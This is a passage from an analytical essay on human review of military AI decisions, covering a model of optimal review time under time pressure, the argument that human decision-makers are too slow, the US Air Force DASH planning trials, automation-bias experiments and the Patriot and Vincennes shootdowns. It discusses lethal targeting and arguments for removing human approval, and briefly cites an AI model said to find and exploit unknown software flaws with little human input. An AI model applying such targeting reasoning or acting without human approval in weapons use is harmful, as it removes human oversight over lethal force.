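| Ship's missiles against a cruise missile eight miles away | About 42 seconds | Approve, if the crew already understands the situation |
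| Interception of a 180 km/h drone | 6 seconds at 300 metres, 10 minutes at 30 km | Interrupt in the first case, approve in the second |
| Repair of a newly disclosed software flaw | Under a day in 2026, under a minute by 2028 if projections hold | Approve now; later, set rules beforehand |
| Strike on the launcher in the valley | 35 minutes | Approve |
| Deliberate targeting | Often a day or more | Approve, or ask for other options |
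| Campaign planning | Days to months | Approve, or ask for other options |

### How long a review should last

In engagements that last longer than seconds but less than days, a person has time for some review, but each extra minute of delay is a disadvantage. A simple model can help estimate how much review is worthwhile.

Suppose that two vehicles of the same length are parked under trees. One is a missile launcher and the other a fuel truck, and they will leave together. A reviewer must choose which to strike. Without any review the choice is a guess, and after *t* minutes of review the chance of choosing correctly is

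1 − 0.5 exp(−*t*/5)

The formula gives 59% after one minute, 82% after five and 93% after ten. The shape of the curve has some support, since Heitz notes that researchers commonly fit curves of this kind to accuracy in laboratory tasks. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) similarly describes urgent choices as ranging from random to fully informed, depending on how long people can look. But the tasks behind these curves last a second or less, and the five-minute figure in the formula is invented.

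The chance that the vehicles are still there after *t* minutes is exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is their average stay, as for the launchers in the previous section. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a strike that is both correct and in time:

exp(−*t*/*m*) × [1 − 0.5 exp(−*t*/5)]

If the vehicles stay for 20 minutes on average, this chance peaks at 64% after about 4.6 minutes of review. If they stay for five minutes or less on average, it is highest with no review.

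That seems to support taking the reviewer out. But without review half of the strikes hit the fuel truck, and the calculation treats hitting the truck as no worse than arriving too late. Suppose instead that a wrong strike costs as much as a right one gains, while a late strike on empty ground costs nothing. The best review time is then 5 ln(1 + *m*/5), where ln is the natural logarithm, and it is never zero:

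| Average stay | Best review time if a wrong strike costs nothing | Best review time if it costs as much as a right one gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | 55 seconds |
| 5 minutes | None | 3.5 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 12.8 minutes |

If the pairs stay for an average of 20 minutes, a reviewer who spends 4.6 minutes on each of 100 pairs makes about 64 right strikes and 16 wrong ones, and the other 20 pairs escape. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each pair makes 60 right strikes and 7 wrong ones, which is about four fewer right strikes and nine fewer wrong ones.

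With the 55-second review in the first row, 60 of the 100 pairs escape on average, and the reviewer makes 23 right strikes and 17 wrong ones, which is barely worth doing. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the best review takes nine minutes, even for vehicles that stay for one minute. They will almost certainly have gone by then, so in practice the commander should hold fire.

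If an expert with good situation awareness learned ten times as fast, the 5 in the accuracy formula would become 0.5. For vehicles that stay one minute on average, the best review time would then be 33 seconds if right and wrong strikes count equally, yielding 48 right strikes and 10 wrong ones. The margin of right over wrong strikes would rise from about 7 to 38. Training and clearer displays could therefore be worth more than removing the person, even when time is very short.

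More accurate software can make review less worthwhile. In the model, the reviewer starts from a guess, but a program might identify the launcher correctly 90% of the time before anyone looks. If review removes the remaining errors at the original five-minute rate, it is no longer worthwhile for vehicles that stay 20 minutes, provided that right and wrong strikes still count equally. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the best review time is eight minutes again. The value of review therefore depends on the software's accuracy and the harm its mistakes do, as well as on speed.

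The model also assumes that people become more accurate the longer they review, up to near certainty. But some evidence stays ambiguous no matter how long anyone looks, and reviewers who are tired or trust the software too much may gain little from extra time. A late strike may also do harm, since civilians can move into the clearing after the vehicles leave. Other targets may be waiting, which is a reason to spend less time on each.

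The model also omits delays elsewhere in the kill chain, but adding them would not change the best review time. If vehicles stay for 20 minutes on average and a missile takes eight minutes to arrive, every chance of success in the model falls by a third, so the same review time remains best. A faster missile would hit more launchers but would not call for a faster review. This assumes that vehicles are equally likely to leave in any given minute. If the crew always leaves at a known time, the reviewer can use each minute saved on the missile's flight.

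## The argument that human decision-makers are too slow

A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes the case against human decision-makers with unusual care. Its argument has four premises:

1. The side with the faster decision cycle wins.
2. Software has reduced the other steps of the cycle to almost nothing.
3. The human decision is therefore what limits speed.
4. A rival will remove that limit by letting machines decide.

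On this argument, a country that keeps a person at the "decide" step will lose. According to the article, the difference in tempo is orders of magnitude, so the human review that seemed prudent in 2020 could now guarantee defeat in some operations. Until a few years ago, governments had to rely on people because only people could carry an attack through from start to finish. Software can now do this in some narrow tasks.

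The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the machine decides about as well as the person. The article partly concedes this problem when it says that, for most of the autonomous systems now in use or under consideration, nobody has the evidence that would justify trusting them.

The premise about rivals is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends largely on how they judge the risk of escalation. The other three premises are about how decisions work, and there is evidence on each.

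### Whether the faster side wins

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* expresses the first premise as a racing metaphor, in which the faster side can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers". The metaphor assumes that both sides are on the same track and that the number of laps determines who wins.

John Boyd, whose OODA loop usually supplies the theory, gave more weight to orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they have seen. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, the political scientist Johnson (2022) contrasts the familiar four-step loop with the fuller version in Boyd's final presentation of 1995, in which orientation governs the other steps. Culture, training and experience influence what people look for, which options occur to them and how they act,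 and the results then alter their orientation. If a bad intelligence report has convinced the analysts watching the valley that every long vehicle there is a missile launcher, a faster cycle would only let them destroy more fuel trucks that they had mistaken for launchers.

Boyd, quoted by Johnson, also warned that junior levels of command, which work faster, must fit within "the larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels", or the organisation loses its coherence. For example, political leaders might decide to spare a city's power grid because peace talks have begun, but their order might take three hours to reach the targeting staff. By then, a staff that attacks six substations an hour will have hit 18, compared with three for a staff that attacks one an hour.

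It is unclear how much Boyd's ideas can prove. Johnson reports other scholars' criticisms that the loop is too simple, adds little outside air combat, borrows its authority from physics and biology, and lacks solid empirical support. Defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt, not as a tested model. If so, neither the loop nor Boyd's emphasis on orientation can establish whether the faster side wins.

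Daniels, writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, has more practical objections. The idea of outpacing the enemy's loop assumes that the enemy decides in much the same way, with similar information. A guerrilla leader who plans one ambush a month is not really competing on speed with a headquarters that makes a new plan every ten minutes. The best moment to act also may not be the earliest. In the valley, holding fire and following the launcher back to its depot might have revealed several more launchers, but staff who cared only about cycle time would have rejected that option. Daniels adds that an emphasis on rapid action can make bad information more damaging, and a competent enemy will try to supply it.

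Even when both sides are fighting the same kind of battle, a gain in speed has to make up for any loss of accuracy it causes. Suppose one headquarters completes three decision cycles an hour and chooses correctly 60% of the time, while its opponent completes two and chooses correctly 90% of the time. Each makes 1.8 good decisions an hour, but the faster one also makes 1.2 bad decisions an hour, compared with 0.2 for the slower one.

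Armed forces can also speed up decisions by letting more junior commanders make them. Johnson points to mission command, in which senior commanders set the aim and junior ones decide how to achieve it. A captain who can act on what she sees doesn't have to wait for a general, which shortens the decision cycle without any software.

The premise is much stronger where success depends directly on finishing first. If an attacker steals data through a software flaw before the defender repairs it, the defender's better understanding of the situation will not recover the data. The same is true when a missile is a few seconds from a ship. But in these cases the defender needs to act within the relevance window. A defender who repairs a flaw a week before anyone tries to exploit it would gain little by repairing it a day earlier.

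### Cheap prediction and human judgement

The economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay use economics to argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They observe that machine learning has lowered the cost of statistical prediction. According to Georgia Tech's summary, a decision also requires data about the situation, judgement about which action best serves one's goals and values, and the action itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink.

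In the valley, software might estimate a 90% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Whether that is enough to justify a strike with a farmhouse 50 metres away depends on how bad it would be to kill the family and how bad it would be to let the launcher fire. A better prediction doesn't answer either question. These values also affect how much time is worth spending on a review, as they did for the reviewer choosing between the launcher and the fuel truck.

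Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will need people to supply data and judgement for many different tasks. They expect opponents then to attack the data and the judgement, according to the abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they had already called human judgement a strategic liability as well as an organisational strength. They predict uncertainty, friction and "chronic controversy" rather than the rapid robotic wars that others predict.

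One reply is that judgement can be valuable and still be slow. If prediction becomes easy and judgement remains scarce, then judgement is the bottleneck, as The Cipher Brief says. The two sides largely agree on the problem but disagree about how to solve it.

Another reply is that commanders can exercise judgement beforehand. A commander could decide on Monday that 95% confidence is enough to strike in open desert, and that nobody may strike within 200 metres of a house. On Tuesday, a prediction that met those rules could trigger an attack without another human decision. Such rules are easier to write for missiles approaching a ship than for vehicles in a town. Easier prediction may therefore lead militaries to automate the decisions that people can write rules for, and may create more work for people on the rest.

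The most serious difficulty is that AI now does more than predict. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) discusses agents built on large language models, which take initiative and interpret information. Suppose an officer asks such an agent to look for threats to a convoy. The agent chooses which sensor feeds to search, treats three parked trucks as suspicious and reports an ambush. By the time the officer reads the report, the agent has done much of the interpreting. The paper argues that human judgement in those parts of the kill chain then has too little effect to serve its purpose.

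The paper argues that using such agents to combine intelligence data conflicts with proposals at the UN talks on conventional weapons and the REAIM summits on military AI that call for human judgement in the use of weapons. It does not conclude that people should be less involved. But it does undermine the reassuring reading of Goldfarb and Lindsay, on which people will keep making the judgements because machines can't. Armed forces that want people to keep making them will have to design their systems accordingly.

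### The DASH trials

The best public evidence on how much software speeds up military planning comes from a series of US Air Force trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software firms and a team of military programmers write tools for one small part of battle management, and service members try them in simulated combat. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 trials covered one.

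In April 2025, crews in DASH-1 had to work out which actions towards a given object were possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold with software tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with theirs. The crews worked unaided first and then used the tools in similar scenarios, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

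DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the best-known figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software generated ten options in roughly 8 seconds, though not all of them would have worked, while the operators generated three in 16 minutes. Claude's example of an error was a proposal to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He partly blamed the short preparation time, and expected that a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

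Other accounts of DASH-2 give different numbers. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that led the trial, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster, while Claude's figures imply 120 times. One operator put the unaided time at about 10 minutes. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, but ten options against the humans' three is only about three times as many. The software was clearly much faster, but the accounts differ too much to rely on any particular multiple.

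The Department of War also says the software is as accurate as people. About 70% of the recommendations from one vendor's tool were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90%. The tools took two weeks to build, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what software can do in late 2026.

Some of the benefit came from considering more options rather than from speed. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job better without putting a crew at risk, and a tool that lists both can remind him of that.

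The task in DASH-3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British crews, was to generate whole courses of action. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software did this in under a minute, accounting for fuel, risk, timing and routes. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. This is the most striking result in the series because the software was better as well as faster.

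The Air Force itself judged the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the judging criteria, the number of plans or the judges' qualifications, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Blind judging would have been worthwhile because the Air Force designed the scenarios and is using the trials to work out what software to buy.

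*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) is an older precedent for doing this more carefully. It describes its method as "Turing-test-like", after the test in which a judge has to tell a computer's answers from a person's. It also describes an experiment at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in which one team of eight US Army officers planned by hand and another team of eight used planning software. The experimenters wanted to know whether the software would make plans formulaic and easier for an enemy to predict, and found no sign that it did. Scoring plans only for viability would miss this problem, because a viable plan can still be predictable.

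The 97% is also the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% is for people in general. The highest of several scores is usually inflated by luck. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 80%, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score about 89% on average. This cannot explain a gap of 49 points, and an air force choosing software would want the best tool. But the comparable figure for what people can do is the best crew's score, or at least the score of a crew doing familiar work.

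Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken the DASH-3 crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. The crews had an hour for problems that included protecting a disabled warship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Most of them knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, they forgot or misremembered the details.

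The software had received the same documents, but staff at the firm behind the winning tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. In Boyd's terms, people had done part of the machine's orientation, and the "under one minute" does not include their time.

The result is still relevant despite these conditions, because a real war would also confront tired and frightened staff with problems they had never seen, and 48% might be realistic for the first week. The result also counts against Johnson's argument that people cope better than software with new situations because they can reason their way to an explanation. But much of what was new to the crews in Las Vegas was written in the briefing, which favours whoever remembers it best. Johnson was thinking of situations for which nobody has a briefing, such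 as an enemy who changes the rules. The trial also had little of the ordinary friction of war. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually.

In May 2026 the Air Force tested three of these functions together in a trial called MASH. The software categorised what was in the battlespace and recommended actions, matched weapons and other capabilities to those actions, and then built complete plans from the matches. Each simulation combined tools from different firms. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and a week later could do five or six in that time.

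This is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and in July Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the analysis was still going on. Sochia's figure, which puts the gain at five- or six-fold, is still more useful than the 8 seconds from DASH-2 because it covers a longer stretch of work and includes the people doing it.

The latest trial took place in July 2026. Henley's article on it for the U.S. Air Force, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, gives no figures for speed or viability, although the Air Force's research laboratory had software measuring the runs as they happened. The scenarios now included rules of engagement that changed during the fight. Ohlund wants to go further and give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test judgement better but be harder to score, since experts could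 disagree about which plans were good.

### How much of the cycle the software removes

The DASH trials support the premise that software can compress much of the staff work, but offer less support for the premise that the remaining delay is the human decision. People spent most of the 16 and 19 minutes drafting options, a task the software took over. People still made the final choice, and the published figures don't show how long that took.

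In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a person as "in the loop" when the person helps create the options, and "on the loop" when the computer ranks the options and the person only makes the final decisions. These terms can be confusing because both people are in the loop in the usual sense, which is that nothing happens until a person approves it. The same article quotes the commander of the Air Force's battle laboratory as saying that a human will always be the final decision-maker.

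Drafting is also only part of the work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. Suppose that a complete cycle takes 60 minutes, including the 16 minutes of drafting. If software drafts the options in 8 seconds, the cycle still takes about 44 minutes, so the whole process is only 1.36 times as fast. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time, and somebody makes that step *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

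1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is 16/60 and *s* is 120. Even if drafting took no time at all, the answer would still be 1.36.

Proponents can reply that, after the drafting tool, software will take over the other steps too. The table shows a hypothetical air strike as more steps are automated. The last row gives the chance that a mobile launcher that stays in place for 20 minutes on average is still there when the weapon arrives.

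| | By hand | Software drafts options | Software does all staff work | Nobody approves either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Other staff work | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Approval | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | None |
| Flight to the target | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 44 minutes | 20 minutes | 18 minutes |
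| Chance that the launcher is still there | 5% | 11% | 36% | 40% |

The gain of only 1.36 times doubles the chance of catching the launcher. Automating the rest of the staff work adds another 25 points to that chance. Removing the person who approves the strike then adds only 4 points, because the aircraft still have to fly there, and basing the aircraft closer or using a faster missile would add more.

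The figures are very different for a software repair. If a program takes one minute each to find a flaw, write a repair and install it, and a person takes 30 minutes to review the repair before installation, removing the person makes the process 11 times faster. Attackers can already move quickly. The Cipher Brief cites Anthropic's description of its Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. The premise that human decision-making limits speed is therefore close to true in cyber defence, where nothing physical has to travel, but it is false for most air strikes and will stay false as long as the weapon takes much longer to arrive than the person takes to decide.

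Tempo matters as well as latency, and software can raise tempo by more than it reduces latency. Sochia's team could handle five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. If a team produces six plans an hour, an officer who needs two minutes to approve each one is busy for only 12 minutes. Approval would hold the team up only if it produced more than 30 plans an hour, and few headquarters have enough aircraft to carry out that many. Those that do can appoint another officer.

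### Reviewing the proposals

Approval can still become the bottleneck if software produces far more than people can read. In DASH-2, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. Even at 30 seconds per solution, which is little time to examine a plan for using force, one person would need more than 50 hours to review one tool's output. Checking it as fast as it arrived would take more than 50 people.

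Nobody needs to read all 6,000 proposals, though. They addressed roughly 20 problems, with about 300 proposals for each. That means 20 decisions in an hour, or three minutes per decision. The tools also ranked their proposals. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each of the top three for every problem can finish the review in half an hour.

Whether three proposals are enough depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, and each proposal has a 70% chance of being valid, at least one of the three will be valid 97% of the time. But errors often have a common cause. A program that ignores cloud may rank three infrared weapons highest, and all three will fail for the same reason. It would be better to show the officer three plans that rely on different weapons or routes, even if the program ranks one of them lower.

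When the software shows an officer only three of 300 options, whoever told it how to rank them has also made part of the decision by excluding the other 297. Experienced officers may find it strange to compare even three, since the fire commanders whom Klein and colleagues interviewed rarely compared options at all.

The Cipher Brief argues that reviewers who redo the machine's work lose most of the time it saved. Reviewers who don't redo it can only check that a target looks roughly right, and under pressure they end up approving whatever appears, so their review adds delay without adding safety. The article compares this to a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government computer systems and American "digital escorts" entered the changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often approved changes they did not understand.

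The escorts failed because they lacked the knowledge for the job, and more time would not have helped them much. A reviewer who knows what to look for can sometimes check a plan properly in much less time than it takes to make one. An officer who suspects that the software does not account for weather can look up the cloud cover over the target in a few seconds, without choosing the weapon again. It is much harder to check the software's assessment of who is in a building, because that assessment may rest on thousands of intercepted calls and images that no reviewer has time to go through.

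## How people judge machine advice under time pressure

An officer who approves a target ten seconds after software proposes it satisfies a rule requiring a human in the loop. Whether the officer also exercised judgement depends on what they would have done if the proposal had been wrong.

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, and 10 of them are mistakes. One officer approves all 100. A second rejects 10 at random, which on average stops one mistaken strike and nine correct ones. A third rejects eight of the mistakes and five of the correct targets. All three may spend ten seconds on each target, but only the third exercises judgement, because that officer rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. Researchers cannot detect this from the approval rate or the time spent. They need to know which proposals were wrong, which is easier to establish in an experiment than in a war.

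### Errors of omission and commission

An error of commission means following a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer orders a strike on a fuel truck that software has labelled a missile launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst sees a real launcher on the screen but does nothing because the software hasn't flagged it. In a meta-analysis of medical studies cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), faulty software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

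Better software makes fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

One reason is that a reviewer who has checked 200 proposals without finding a mistake comes to see checking as wasted effort. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, adds that attention may wane when the job shrinks to monitoring a display, and that skills may decay. The errors may also become harder to spot. Early software might mistake a hay lorry for a launcher, which anyone can see is wrong. Once engineers have fixed that, the remaining mistakes will be ones like the fuel truck under a net, which can fool a person too.

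More accurate software can still be safer, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, so five mistakes get through in every 100 proposals. If an improved program is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch a tenth of its errors, only 0.9 get through, although the reviewers now prevent almost no mistakes. But if the headquarters uses the better program to strike six times as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes goes back up to about five.

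Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* attributes part of the problem to speed. It describes "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders assume that the machine has already vetted output that arrives quickly. This is plausible, but the experiments only partly support it.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. It involved 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft.

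In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That understates the adviser's influence, because random advice agrees with a person's first answer half the time. If people seldom switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds in which it disagreed.

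How readily people followed an algorithm depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated the chance of people switching answers at each level. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Their explanation is that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little become overconfident in it, and people who know more learn its limits.

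Switching can be reasonable, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone with that record has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". Better evidence for the explanation comes from people who did badly in practice. Their use of the algorithm's advice became more accurate as their AI background increased, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

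People also judged human and machine advisers by different standards. They followed the human most often among well-tested advisers but preferred the algorithm among those still in testing, perhaps because they expected a half-trained program to do better than a half-trained person.

### The West Point study

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets training to become army officers at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

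According to the paper's tables, cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice and civilians in 23%. The text gives much lower rates, averaging about 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, and the paper does not explain the difference. Including the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, would not account for the gap, because it would lower the tables' figures only to about 12% and 20%.

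The researchers may instead have divided the switches in each condition by all the rounds with advice, when they should have used only that condition's rounds. The civilians' rates of 12.1% for algorithms and 11.1% for human analysts add up to the tables' 23%. But the cadets' 6.5% and 6.1% add up to less than 13%, so this cannot be the full explanation. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than civilians.

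The stated reliability of the adviser swayed the cadets, and its source did not. These are the rates in the text:

| Adviser | Cadets switched | Civilians switched |
|---|---|---|
| Described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to what the cadets had been told. But the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. The cadets were responding to a label, and an officer who does the same depends on whoever wrote it. If a manufacturer tested a system in a desert, "extensively tested" could mislead a careful officer using it in a forest.

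The study's strongest result concerns errors of commission, which the researchers measured in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer and civilians had an 18.2% chance, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

Its figures for algorithm aversion are much weaker. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and civilians in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than over-reliance. The researchers say they counted only cases in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but they list 516 cases for the cadets, about the number of all easy rounds with advice from an algorithm (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%). The 44.4% therefore probably includes many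 cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

The study also cannot show that military training made the difference, because participants were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. More of them were men, and more had studied science or engineering. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Kahn and colleagues suggest that AI education helped, but AI background did not predict errors of commission once they controlled for the other factors.

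The participants were students who worked alone on an online survey, with a median length of 12 minutes, for a tiny bonus in their course grade. None of them was tired, frightened or responsible for a death, and no commander was waiting for an answer. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft, but the researchers describe no separate limit for weighing the advice. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

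### Military experiments that found no automation bias

Two other experiments with military participants found even less deference to machines. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

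Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study, but argues that scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it may become accepted without evidence. The experiment is evidence against the idea that soldiers defer to anything a computer produces, but participants' preference for a human source doesn't show that they can spot mistakes. Extra detail made participants trust the two sources equally, which would be an improvement only if that trust in the machine were justified.

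In the other experiment, reported by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 81 Australian cadets operated a simulated remote-controlled gun. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

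Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, and even there correct labels did not measurably help. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them altogether. The sample of 81 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

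These cadets could see the stranger for themselves. An officer who ignores a label on a clear video might still accept the same software's conclusion about who is in a building, which is much harder to check.

### What time pressure changes

Time pressure could make people more likely to accept machine advice, because it saves them the effort of working out the answer, or more likely to ignore it, because reading and weighing it takes time. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found people relied more on automation under time pressure and another that found they relied on it less.

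In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an algorithm and 4.1 points more often after advice from a human analyst. These rounds combined a shorter time limit with more hidden features, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The similar increase for both advisers suggests that people who are less sure of their own answer rely more on any advice.

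Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure separately, with 28 pathology professionals. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each session, a clock counted down from ten seconds. The researchers measured reliance as

|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

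where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one. The result is 0 if people ignore the AI and 1 if they adopt its answer. Someone who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant increase.

The countdown did not make participants abandon correct answers more often. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. With or without the countdown, participants received wrong AI advice and changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 19 of 280 cases, or about 7%. In these cases, however, their final estimates were less accurate under time pressure, missing the true value by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it.

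The experiment found only 38 such cases in total, so it could easily have missed a difference in frequency. Some of the 38 may also have had little to do with the AI, since people who judge the same image twice, weeks apart, do not always give the same answer.

AI support still helped on average, reducing the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. People in a hurry have weaker evidence of their own, so it can be reasonable for them to give more weight to a machine that works equally well under time pressure. The drawback is that they also follow it further when it is wrong.

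In a targeting cell, time pressure is more likely to come from a queue of cases than from a ten-second limit, and Rosbach and colleagues note that the same is true of hospitals. An officer with 400 targets to approve in a shift may check each of the first hundred and then stop checking. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

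During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) says Patriot crews trusted automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. Horowitz and Kahn describe a wider series of failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because established practice was to default to the automated settings.

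The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado look less gullible in the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry than in the usual account. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules for defending themselves against the kind of missile their system had reported. Their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of on recognising false alarms. They acted on a false classification, which is an error of commission, but their procedures and training had made that error likely.

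The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in July 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The US Navy's investigation supports only a narrower claim. The Aegis system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between first seeing it as a possible threat and deciding to fire. Aegis had displayed data that pointed to an airliner but had not identified the aircraft as one, so the crew misread or misreported good data rather than considering and rejecting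 a machine's advice.

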